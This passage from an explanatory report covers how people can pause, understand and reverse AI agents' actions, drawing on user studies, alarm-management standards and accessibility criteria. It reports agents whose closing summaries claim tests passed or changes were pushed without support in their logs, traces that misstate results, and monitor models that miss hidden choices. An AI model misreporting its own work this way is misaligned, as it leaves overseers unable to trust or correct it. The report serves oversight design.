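- People can end an intervention quickly and undo its effects if necessary.
- The system records interventions and what followed, and people can add their reasons.
- Users can choose among the different kinds of intervention that make sense for the work.
- Users can intervene separately in what the system senses, decides or does. A mailbox owner could hide a folder from the agent, correct its idea of "old", or block deletion.

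Two of the seven conflict when time is short. Six kinds of intervention, applied separately to sensing, deciding and acting, are too many choices for someone who has just seen files disappear. A product can offer pause and stop on the first screen and show the finer choices once the agent is on hold.

The fifth requirement is easy to skip. Herrmann argues that people who keep making the same intervention should change the system permanently. For example, if the owner pauses the agent every week to protect the school's messages, the harness could use its record to suggest a standing rule for her to approve or refuse.

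Herrmann says that no empirical study has derived requirements of this kind. The seven requirements draw partly on established rules for interface design and partly on reasoning about how people and technical systems work together. The examples are self-parking cars, warehouse orders and industrial pumps, so applying the requirements to AI agents is an extrapolation. They are also hard to test, because no complete system of this kind exists yet and the situations that call for one are rare and hard to reproduce. A product could meet all seven and still fail its users, so they are best used as a checklist for finding gaps in a design.

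### Undo depends on what happened beforehand

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. Someone can reverse an action only if they have the old version or the action hasn't taken full effect yet, and both depend on decisions made before the run began. There are three common ways to prepare.

Staging, which YoloFS uses, lets the user undo the work by discarding the staged copy. This is the cleanest method, but other people cannot use the results until someone has reviewed them.

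A snapshot is a copy of the whole system at one moment. It is simple to make, but restoring it also undoes legitimate work done since then. Suppose a shop takes a snapshot at nine, staff enter 60 orders, and an agent corrupts the price list at eleven. Restoring the snapshot repairs the prices but erases the orders. A log of each change, with the old and new values, would let the shop reverse only what the agent did. The shop should reverse the latest change first, because later changes often depend on earlier ones. With either method, the shop must store the snapshot or log where the agent's credentials don't give it access.

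Delayed sending holds an action for a while before it takes effect. Gmail's "Undo send" waits up to thirty seconds before sending a message, so undoing cancels the send rather than recalling the message from the recipient. Moving a message to the trash similarly delays its deletion. If the office manager's harness had held all 40 payments until five o'clock, her stop at 2:32 would have prevented every one.

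The length of the delay should depend on how soon someone is likely to notice a mistake. Thirty seconds is enough for a person who spots the wrong name just after pressing "Send", but the owner of an agent that works overnight needs the messages to wait until morning. Longer delays keep suppliers waiting for their money and customers for their answers, so it makes sense to delay only the actions that would do the most harm.

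No preparation can reverse the spread of information. Once a confidential file has reached a stranger, deleting it from the sender's computer doesn't remove the stranger's copy. People can make up for some completed actions with new ones, such as asking a supplier for a refund or writing to correct an earlier email. These depend on someone else's cooperation and may fail, so the button should say "Ask for a refund" or "Send a correction". If it says "Undo", the person who presses it may believe the problem has gone away.

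## How can a person see what an agent is doing in time to act?

Before using any control during an incident, a person needs to know what is happening, what it has already affected, what will happen next and what they can do about it. The first three correspond roughly to what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as noticing what happened, understanding its significance and anticipating what may follow.

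Most products offer a trace, which is a poor way to answer these questions. It lists steps in the order the agent took them, so a deletion from an hour ago may be hundreds of lines above the newest entry. It describes actions, and the reader has to work out their effects. It contains little about what the agent will do next, and usually nothing about what the reader can still reverse.

An agent's output is also too long to read in time. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). An adult reads about five tokens a second, so one minute of output takes six to nine minutes to read. The paper also cites a figure from Anthropic of about 3,200 words for a single task, which take more than thirteen minutes to read. If the mailbox owner read that much while her agent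 deleted 2.5 messages a second, she would lose about 2,000 messages before she reached the end.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can find errors in an agent's trace and whether a better display helps. They ran three studies with twelve participants each, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which works in a web browser and shows its plan, a text entry for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

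In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe searches. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right figure.

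A trace records what the agent reported doing, which may differ from what happened. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked people whether the agent's answer to a finished task was correct. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The Citation display gave the answer in a short text whose phrases linked to screenshots. The Specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and then the agent's assumptions.

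| Display | Accuracy when the answer was wrong | Accuracy when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The differences in the first column may rest on only a few judgements, since the percentages are consistent with 9, 12 and 15 correct out of 23. Each display also had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more useful than the scores. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can take sensible steps and still misread one price, and a flowchart shows the steps without the price. The Specification display had a weakness too, because some participants lost track of how the agent had got its answer and went back to the full trace.

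The final interface combined the two. It listed requirements and assumptions and linked each to the relevant trace entry and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the trace. The paper reports this difference as a Hedges' g of -0.65, where the minus sign means people were faster with the new interface. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, a random catch with the new interface would be faster than a random catch with the trace about two times in three, compared with one in two if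 there were no effect.

Accuracy hardly changed, with 35 of 48 judgements correct (73%) using the trace and 37 (77%) using the new interface (g = 0.18). The paper's other averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers.

When people missed an error, however, they were more confident with the new interface. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 (g = 0.85). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements caused this. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported it as met.

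Samples this small give imprecise estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors runs from -1.54 to 0.12, so the data fit anything from a very large saving to a slight loss. For accuracy it runs from -0.52 to 0.94, which means the study found no clear effect but could easily have missed a useful one. The interval for misplaced confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater for caught and missed errors, because those calculations treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people. A study of twelve people can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is or which of two fairly similar displays is better.

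The misplaced confidence still matters because it fits a long line of research in which explanations of an AI system's output failed to help people judge it. Even with the better interface, participants needed almost four minutes to find an error, and they were calmly reviewing a finished task. That is another reason to pause an agent first and look for the exact error afterwards.

### Watching two panels at once

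Many agents that operate a browser show their written plan in one panel and the live page in another. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people supervise an agent with this split screen. The web pages contained dark patterns, designs that manipulate the user, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could pause a recording, or skip it to reject what the agent was doing.

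Supervision generally helped. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show that ten improved, four stayed the same and two got worse. Participants avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone, but they avoided forced registration less often when supervising (25%) than when working alone (40%). Much of the benefit came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, even if they had not recognised the manipulation, and unexpected behaviour is also a sensible reason to pause an agent.

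The split screen made supervision unnecessarily hard. Eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions while doing so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants also narrowed their attention to whatever the agent was looking at. One said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones."

The study used recordings, so nobody could redirect the agent or see it respond, which limits what the study can show. But following two changing panels is unlikely to be easier in an emergency. Tang and colleagues recommend putting the agent's reasons on the page itself, next to the action they explain, along with a compact timeline. By the same principle, an interface for incidents would show the action, its effect and the pause button together, so that the person has one place to look.

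### The agent's account of its own work

People who do not have time to read the trace usually read the agent's closing summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the harness's logs in 5,851 real programming sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. When a language model was used to reconstruct the log from the summary alone, listing only the types of action, it recovered about a fifth of the log.

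Every summary leaves things out, and the reader cannot tell whether an omission is harmless, such as forty files that the agent merely opened, or important. Summaries gave almost the same amount of detail whether or not the developer later had to change the agent's work, so a short summary does not indicate a problem. Summaries were also least faithful when the reader most needed them, because the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its summary followed the order of that plan instead of the order of the actual work.

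Some of the agents' claims had no support in their logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed only searches through the test files. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the team's shared copy, but its log showed no command that would do so. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They chose the claims to cover a range of cases, so this is not an estimate of how often summaries are wrong. A small model from 2025 did the same check and accepted 66, which is a reason not to rely on another model to verify a summary, though a stronger model might do better.

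The harness can do some of this checking without a model. The display can link each action claimed in the summary to the command that performed it. A claim about a result, such as "the bug is fixed", needs a link to the test that confirmed it. If the log contains no such test, the display should label the claim "not checked".

The harness can also list the dangerous actions itself. Of the 355,942 actions in these sessions, only 1,148 (about one in 310) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A person could read such a list in a few seconds, but it would miss any harmful action that didn't match a pattern.

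### Choices the user never saw

An agent can also do damage through a choice that looks ordinary in the log. For example, it may drop incomplete records before an analysis, which changes the group of people the results describe. That choice may be right, but the user should know about it.

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test whether a second model acting as a monitor can find such choices and point to the evidence. It has three sets of 100 software examples:

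- In SpecGAP, the researchers removed several rules from a task description. The monitor has to find where the program settles a question that the description now leaves open.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each program so that it no longer matched its description but still passed its existing tests. The monitor has to find the changes.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to find the choice that caused the objection, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

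FeedbackTrace is closest to an incident. Of the eight models tested, the best two cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61 of the 100 sessions, which is a generous measure of success. They worked from a record that software had first grouped into requests, actions and responses. With the raw record, no model scored above 55.

Longer records made the task harder. Three of the models averaged 0.67 on the shortest third of the raw records and 0.42 on the longest third. Grouping the record raised the average for the longest third by about 0.11. People depend most on the monitor during these long runs, because they are least able to follow them on their own.

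A monitor can still report choices that a person would otherwise never hear about. The researchers added theirs to Codex for five research tasks. In one, a connection test had passed only because the program reused an old response. The monitor reported that nobody had yet tested the live connection, which Codex did not disclose when it ran without the monitor. These five selected cases illustrate the idea but cannot show how often it works. If the monitor misses four objections in ten, the screen should not indicate that all is well whenever the monitor reports nothing.

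### Alarm floods and how plants limit them

An alert is meant to get a person to look at an agent immediately, but it competes with every other alert for that person's attention. Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with this problem for decades. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso site where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one twelve-hour shift, or about twelve a minute. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, describes the Milford Haven refinery, where staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion in 1994.

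Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. A flood typically begins at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The international standard IEC 62682, the American standard ISA-18.2, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, set limits. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their figures. The last column below applies the targets to one person watching ten agents for eight hours.

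| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor | Ten agents, eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | About 1 in ten minutes | More than 2 | About 48 alerts, or 5 per agent |
| Highest rate | At most 10 in ten minutes | More than 20 | At most 1 per agent in ten minutes |
| Time spent in a flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% | Under 5 minutes |
| Stale alarms (still active after about a day) | Under 5 (IEC and ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 | Under 5 |
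| Priorities | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure | About 38 low, 7 medium, 2 high |

IEC (2022) and EEMUA (2024) have since published new editions, which a team should check before formally adopting the limits. The average rate is based on an estimate that an operator needs ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the fault and see the process recover. According to ISA Interchange, the blog of the society behind ISA-18.2, fewer than six alarms an hour is very likely to be acceptable, twelve is about the most a person can manage, and more than thirty is very likely too many, though not everyone agrees with these numbers. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, people can handle ten alarms in ten minutes only briefly, and only if each has a simple response, such as starting a spare pump.

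Plants keep to the limits mainly by removing alarms. In a review called rationalisation, a team decides whether each alarm is needed and how urgent it is. Under HSE's test, every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have enough time to carry it out. A plant with limited time can start with the few alarms that go off most often.

Other methods deal with alarms that are useful only some of the time. A short delay can stop an alarm from "chattering," or switching on and off repeatedly. An operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time before it returns automatically. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes two automatic methods. State-based alarming changes an alarm's settings when equipment starts up or shuts down, so that low pressure in a switched-off pump does not raise an alarm. Flood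 suppression temporarily hides the alarms engineers expect after a shutdown and leaves the most relevant ones visible.

### One person and ten agents

With ten agents, the difficulty is knowing which one to look at. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science (2026)* describes overseeing many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, and links it to alarm management. Most people now supervise fewer than ten. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents, and eight of them usually ran three at once. Even so, the developers missed requests for input, overlooked stalled agents, and forgot which window belonged to which task.

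The researchers then built a dashboard that shows the state of every agent and marks those that need attention, along with tools for planning and for recording each run. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without the system. They completed tasks at a 63% higher rate with it and supervised, on average, one more agent at their busiest moment. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent, which suggests that a dashboard can help a person keep up with the work without helping them judge or correct it.

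The plant limits are a reasonable starting point for alerts about agents, though IChemE Safety Centre warns that other industries will need to adjust them. If ten agents share an allowance of one alert every ten minutes, each can raise one about every hundred minutes. Ten agents that each raise an alert every fifteen minutes produce forty an hour, well above ISA's upper figure, even though each agent's rate seems low. Participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took nearly four minutes to judge each answer. At that speed, a person who only reviewed alerts and corrected nothing could get through about sixteen an hour.

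Most messages from agents should therefore not be alerts. "Task finished" needs no response and belongs in a list. A question about which folder to use can be a low-priority alert, because the agent can wait. Medium priority suits harm that is growing but still reversible. High priority should mean that permanent harm is close and only a person can prevent it. By the plants' proportions, there would be about two high-priority alerts a day. If there are twenty, either the agents have too much freedom or someone has set the priorities badly.

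The display should group alerts that share a cause. If the company's mail server goes down and each of the ten agents raises three alerts, thirty messages arrive within a minute, and none of them identifies the cause. The display should show one alert, "Mail server not responding: 10 agents affected", with the thirty messages underneath. Grouping them is safer than deleting them, because one may concern a different problem. An agent that loses and regains a connection every few seconds should also produce one alert with a count.

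A crashed agent raises no alerts, so the harness has to report when an agent has made no progress for, say, ten minutes. Shelving an agent's alerts (silencing them for an hour, for example) can also hide trouble, so a high-priority alert should still get through.

People may not act on a warning even when it is correct. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 56% of developers accepted harmful code from an agent while a monitor's warning was on the screen. Some said they had not dwelt on the alerts. This is another reason to hold any irreversible step until someone answers.

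### An incident screen

Suppose a manager has ten agents running, and one of them is tidying the company's customer records. At 2:23 pm an alert opens this screen:

> The customer agent may be merging records of different people. You asked it to "merge duplicate customers", and it assumed that everyone at the same address is one customer. It had changed 1,260 records between 2:02 pm and 2:23 pm, according to the customer database, and you can restore all of them. It will change about 60 more a minute. The 310 emails planned for 2:30 pm will wait for your answer, because nobody can recall them. It is not known whether the billing system has used the merged records. You can pause the customer agent, see 5 merged pairs, or call billing. Your other 9 agents have no urgent alerts, but the travel agent has been waiting 12 minutes for an answer.

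Nobody has tested this screen, but each line has a reason. The first line names the agent and the problem because a hurried person may read nothing else. It includes the word "may" because monitors make mistakes.

The second line puts the request beside the agent's assumption. Participants in the display studies praised the lists of assumptions and sometimes used them to find errors, but sequences of steps that looked reasonable often misled them. The manager can see at once that a family sharing an address is several customers. She does not have to guess the agent's reason, whereas most people watching the split screen did.

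The count comes from the database because an agent's report of its own work is unreliable, as the missing pizza item and the tests that never ran show. The time of the count matters because the number is still rising. As in an approval prompt, an undo can be promised only if there are saved copies to restore.

The line about what comes next covers the part of situation awareness that a trace leaves out. The manager can also use it to judge how long she can spend reading. Each minute adds about 60 records to restore, but the emails, which would do permanent harm, are on hold.

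"Not known" has its own line because participants wanted to see what the agent had failed to find out, and ticks may have made people too confident. If the screen left out billing, the manager might assume someone had checked it.

"Pause" is the first button because people took minutes to find an error even with a good display. The five merged pairs appear on the same screen, so she can check the alert against real records without opening the trace or switching between panels. If she finds parents merged with their children, she knows the agent is making bad merges. If all five pairs are true duplicates, she should look at more before she resumes the agent, because five correct merges are weak evidence that the others are correct.

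The last line is there because even developers with about three agents missed stalls and requests for input. The manager can leave the travel agent waiting while she deals with the customer records, without having to remember that it is waiting.

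## Can the person who needs the control reach and use it?

The incident screen for the customer agent helps a manager only if she can open and read it. She may be on a train with a weak signal, or she may be blind and use a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a braille display. The customers whose records the agent is merging have no incident screen to open.

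### Reaching a control from another device

People can now stop some coding agents from a phone. GitHub's *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (2026) describes a feature that lets users watch a Copilot agent's session live, answer approval prompts and stop the session from a phone, a website or a code editor. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* describes a similar feature for Claude Code.

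In both products, someone has to set up remote control before anything goes wrong. Unless the user has turned the feature on, they can steer a Copilot session only from the machine where it runs, according to GitHub's *About remote control*. In both products, business users also need an administrator to allow it. A user who first thinks of using their phone when they are already on the train won't find the session on it. Remote steering is a security risk because whoever holds the phone can give instructions to an agent on the owner's computer. A remote control that can only stop the agent carries much less risk, so a product could turn that on for every run and leave remote steering off.

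The stop control should have the same name and place on every device. Yue had a phone in her hand but still had to run to her computer. A team should also try each emergency control on the phone, because some may be missing. In Claude Code, for example, the command that reopens an earlier session works only in the terminal.

A phone app is also a poor backup if it depends on the program that has frozen. Claude Code's mobile screen shows the session running on the user's machine, so if that session hangs, the phone may not help. The backup should bypass the agent's own software and go through either a separate stop service or the account the agent is using. For example, the mailbox owner could revoke the agent's access in her mail provider's security settings.

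The effect of a lost connection also depends on which end loses it. If the computer running Claude Code is awake but offline, the agent can't receive new steps, because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. A command already running may finish, but the session ends after more than about ten minutes offline. If the phone loses its signal, the agent keeps working and the owner sees an old status. The phone should therefore show the time of the last update and never present an old status as current.

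Signing in takes time too. The World Wide Web Consortium's *What's New in WCAG 2.2* lists the criteria added in 2023 to its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a widely used standard for making websites usable by disabled people. Under one criterion, signing in may not depend on remembering a password, copying out a code or solving a puzzle, unless the site offers another method or some help, such as support for password managers. The criterion is meant for people with cognitive disabilities, but someone just woken by an alert may not remember a password either.

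Stopping an agent can also require less proof of identity than starting one. A link that only pauses one run does little harm if the wrong person uses it, so the harness could accept it from any device that received the alert. Reading the trace, restarting the agent and undoing its work should still require a full sign-in. An agent that answers a hospital's telephones would need stricter checks on who can stop it.

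The person also has to receive the alert. In Claude Code, the model decides when to send a notification to the phone, typically when a long task finishes or needs a decision. A focus mode on an iPhone or battery saving on an Android device may then delay or hide it. In an emergency, the harness should send the alert by a fixed rule and keep trying until someone opens it, perhaps with a phone call after two minutes and a call to a colleague after five.

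### When nobody answers

Agent demonstrations usually show a person pressing "Approve" or "Deny". In El Bruno's *What happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026), a developer recalls being asked at a live session what happens if the person does neither. The harness can wait, let the request expire, or pass it to someone else.

*Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a guide from the workflow software company Temporal, describes an agent that can wait hours, days or indefinitely for a person's answer without using computing power. But the facts can change while it waits. If the agent asks at midnight to book a hotel room and the traveller approves at eight, the price may have doubled. Before acting on a late answer, the harness should check that the price, recipient and files are still the same, and ask again if they aren't.

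Temporal's agent cancels the action if the request times out. After that, tapping "Allow" on the old notification should only open a new request. The harness should also treat repeated requests for the same action as one, or the agent could wear its owner down by asking every minute.

Developer documentation from AWS suggests notifying a second reviewer, escalating to management, or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the operation. These work well together because the harness can block the action while it tries to reach another person. That person needs the same facts as the first reviewer and the authority to decide.

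Trains have long had dead man's switches, which apply the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle or pedal. A request that expires safely works the same way for a single action, which the agent doesn't take if nobody responds. A broader version would halt the whole run unless the owner checked in every half hour.

People can defeat a dead man's switch, sometimes by accident. Near Sydney in 2003, a train driver died of a heart attack and the weight of his body held the pedal down. Many trains now also require the driver to respond to a regular signal. Boat owners sometimes tie the engine cut-off cord to the boat instead of to themselves. Check-ins for agents would have a similar weakness, since a person who taps "Still here" forty times a day has probably stopped looking at what the agent is doing. Check-ins make the most sense for a few long runs that could do serious harm.

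Stopping is not always safe when the person in charge doesn't respond. A train can brake, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so some small planes descend or land by themselves if the pilot is unresponsive. Likewise, an agent that gets no reply halfway through moving a database should start the closing procedure instead of halting abruptly.

To choose a default, a designer can compare the two possible errors. Let *q* be the chance that the action is wrong. The agent should go ahead without an answer only if:

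*q* × cost of a wrong action < (1 − *q*) × cost of holding back a right one

Suppose the agent wants to pay a $9,000 invoice, the late fee is $50, and there is a 5% chance that the invoice is false. Paying without an answer has an expected cost of $450, and holding the payment has an expected cost of $47.50, so the harness should hold it. Paying would be the better default only if the chance of a false invoice were below about 1 in 180.

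Under the rule, acting is sometimes the better choice. If an agent sees strange charges and asks whether to freeze a company card, a needless freeze might cost $20 in inconvenience, while a missed theft might cost $2,000. Even if theft is only 10% likely, the expected cost is $18 for freezing the card and $200 for leaving it open.

These figures are invented, and a real designer will seldom know *q*, but a rougher rule is still useful. If only one of the two errors is permanent, the default should avoid that one. The harm from an error can also change with time. A supplier may not mind waiting a day but may stop deliveries after a month, so the harness might hold the payment overnight and pass the request to a second person at noon. The prompt should state the default, for example "If nobody answers by 5:00 pm, this payment will not go out." There seem to be no published figures on how often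 people leave agents' requests unanswered, so each team will have to count its own.

### Accessibility criteria for prompts and stop buttons

Most of the older WCAG criteria carried over into version 2.2 essentially unchanged, and several apply directly to agent controls. Each criterion has a level, from A (the most basic) through AA to AAA (the strictest).

An approval prompt that expires sets a time limit. Under W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)*, such a limit is acceptable if the user can turn it off, lengthen it in advance to at least ten times the default, or extend it at least ten times as it runs out. For example, a prompt that expires after two minutes could have a setting for twenty minutes. If the prompt relies on extensions instead, the user must get a warning and at least 20 seconds to respond with a simple action, such as pressing the space bar. There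 are exceptions, including for limits longer than 20 hours. W3C based the numbers on clinical experience and other guidelines, and accepts that 20 seconds will be too short for some people.

A better design lets the request expire without harm and lets the user reopen it later from a list, so missing the prompt only causes a delay.

The criterion also covers anything that happens by itself after a set time. A ten-second countdown before a reversible action, like the one Yan suggests, would need a setting that lets the user extend it to as much as 100 seconds, or one of the other remedies. W3C also treats text as having a time limit if it moves faster than the user can read. A fast-scrolling trace therefore needs its own pause button, labeled, for example, "Pause scrolling", so that nobody mistakes it for the button that pauses the agent.

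Once an agent is doing harm, no setting can give the user more time to stop it. If a screen-reader user needs an extra minute to find the stop button, the mailbox agent deletes another 150 messages. The designer can give that person more time only by slowing the agent or holding its permanent actions.

W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* covers short messages that appear without moving the keyboard focus, the place on the page where the next keystroke takes effect. The page's code has to mark these messages so that a screen reader can announce them. Without that marking, a blind person hears nothing when "Stopping" changes to "Stopped". If "9 payments pending" changes to "3 payments pending" and the code marks only the number, the screen reader may say just "three". W3C also warns against making a page too "chatty". An agent's interface could easily become so if the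 screen reader announced every line of the trace, and the user could then miss the word "Stopped". It is better to announce only changes that matter, such as "Stopping", "Stopped", "Could not stop" and "Request expired".

An approval prompt usually takes keyboard focus when it opens, so screen readers announce it. But if the focus lands on the "Allow" button, someone who is typing a message at that moment may press it with the space bar or Enter without reading the prompt. The focus should land on the prompt's heading instead.

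W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.8* sets a minimum size of 24 by 24 CSS pixels (a unit that allows for differences between screens) for buttons and other targets. A smaller button can still pass if it has enough space around it, so a stop button can pass and still be hard to hit. For important controls, W3C recommends meeting the stricter criterion of 44 by 44 CSS pixels (*Understanding SC 2.5.5 Target Size (Level AAA)*). "Allow" and "Refuse" also need a clear gap between them. W3C gives the example of a retiree with a hand tremor who keeps hitting "Cancel" when aiming for "Submit".

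The criterion in W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.1 Keyboard (Level A)* requires that people be able to do everything from a keyboard without having to time their keystrokes. This also helps people who use speech input or a sip-and-puff device, which the computer treats as a keyboard. A product fails if the only way to stop the agent from the keyboard is to hold down Escape for three seconds or press it twice quickly, which designers may be tempted to require to prevent accidental stops. Similarly, a criterion new in WCAG 2.2 requires a "slide to stop" control to have an alternative that works with a simple tap.

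W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.1 Use of Color (Level A)* rules out colour as the only visual way to convey information. A green dot for a running agent and a red one for a stopped agent need the words "Running" and "Stopped" beside them.

A control can meet all these criteria and still be hard to use. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which blind people struggled to find, understand and operate technically accessible controls. The criteria are a minimum, and only tests with disabled people can show whether a particular stop button works for them.

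### Blind and low-vision people using agents

Peng, Li and colleagues (*Morae*, 2025) gave four blind and low-vision people a browser agent for a week and collected 638 requests. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks but had correctly completed only 189. In 182 of the other 295, the request had left a choice open. For example, when one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, several flavours had the same lowest price, and the agent picked one. Interviews suggested that in 95% of such cases the participants hadn't realised there was a choice. A stop button would not have helped in those cases, because the participants had no reason to press it.

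The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses at these points. At each step, the model checks the request and the page for choices the user has left open. If one matters, the agent pauses, plays a tone and shows a short form with labelled options that a screen reader can navigate. Other sounds mark clicks, typing and completed actions, so the user can follow the work without reading a trace.

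Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. Morae made 59.7% of its pauses at the right step and missed about three in ten of the pauses it should have made. It succeeded on 65.6% of the tasks that needed a pause, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator, but on only 44.8% of the tasks that didn't, compared with 55.5% for Operator. Pausing more often therefore has drawbacks even for the people the agent is meant to help, and one participant wanted users to be able to set how often it paused.

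Ten other blind and low-vision people tried Morae, Operator and a simpler agent. They completed 5.5 tasks on average with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the simpler agent. With Morae, more of their choices matched what they wanted, but they also took longer (129 seconds on average, against 87 with Operator and 56 with the simpler agent), mainly because they were making choices that the other agents had made for them. Operator's live view lets a sighted person supervise it, but the view is a stream of pictures, so participants could not use their own screen readers to check what Operator had done.

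Kodandaram and colleagues followed eight blind people for three weeks as they used an agent on their own Windows computers. The researchers had built a screen-reader-friendly interface for giving commands, following progress and reviewing actions. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, fully completed 52.5% of 1,258 commands and partly completed another third. In one case, it was supposed to add a single sheet to an Excel file but kept adding more, which a sighted user would probably have noticed at once. Participants wanted to approve, change or stop an action before it took effect. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some avoided using the agent for banking or passwords, so the success rate covers only the tasks they trusted it with.

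Agents also seem to work best in a way that blind people cannot easily follow. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78% of everyday computer tasks in its normal mode but only 42% when it had to use a screen reader. A blind person who takes over from an agent may therefore find the work hard to reach or understand from the keyboard.

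The success rates in these studies are probably out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The larger gap is that neither Peng and colleagues nor Kodandaram and colleagues timed how long a blind person takes in an emergency to notice a harmful action, find the stop control and confirm that it worked. Both studies also had very few participants, and neither was about people who are deaf, have limited movement or have cognitive disabilities.

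### Stress, noise and small screens

Some situations give people needs similar to those of disabled people. W3C notes that larger buttons also help someone using one hand or riding a shaky bus. A person in a noisy warehouse can't hear an alert and needs a vibration or a flash, as a deaf person does. People reading in a second language need more time and simpler words, and W3C notes that they include some deaf people whose first language is a sign language. Short text and fixed controls suit both stressed users and many people with cognitive disabilities.

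The comparison is a good argument for building these features, but it has limits. The person in the warehouse can walk outside and the person on the bus will get off, but a blind person has the same needs at every moment and often uses different technology to meet them. A huge red button helps a stressed sighted user but not a blind one. Needs also differ among disabled people. Some people with a narrow field of vision prefer small controls packed close together, while others with low vision want large ones, so the size of the controls should be adjustable.

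A team can't test accessibility by putting sighted volunteers under pressure. Disabled users feel pressure too, and nobody knows how much it adds to the time they already need.

### People with no interface

Some of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected harmed people who had never used the agent. The AWS customers in the Kiro outage had no control they could use, and neither did the neighbours who heard the Alexa.

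An organisation can at least give such people a way to reach someone who can pause the agent. An email from the office manager's payment agent might end like this:

> An AI agent sent this message for Hartley Supplies. If something is wrong, reply to this email or call or text 555-0142. The agent will do nothing more on your account until a person has looked at it. Reference: 4417.

The reference identifies the run, so whoever takes the call can find it quickly. The harness, not the model, should place the hold, and it should do so after any reply, because strangers cannot know which word counts as a command and a needless hold on one account does little harm.

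A stop that outsiders can use should be narrow, because a prankster who could halt the whole agent could shut down a hospital's telephone line. Some people might also use a stop to delay paying a bill they owe, so the organisation needs to review each one promptly. But if five people complain about the same agent within an hour, the harness should raise a high-priority alert, and it may be sensible to pause the agent until someone has investigated.

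A customer facing an outage sees only that the service is down and can't tell that an agent is involved, so the contact route has to be easy to find and has to work even when the service does not. Under a WCAG criterion, sites that repeat their contact details across pages should keep them in a consistent place, but the criterion does not require a site to provide any.

This part of the control design has the least evidence behind it. Wang and colleagues document incidents in which outsiders were harmed, but there appear to be no published trials of a stop control for outsiders. A team that builds one should record how often outsiders use it, how long they wait for an answer and how many holds turn out to be justified.

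## How should people's work be arranged around agents?

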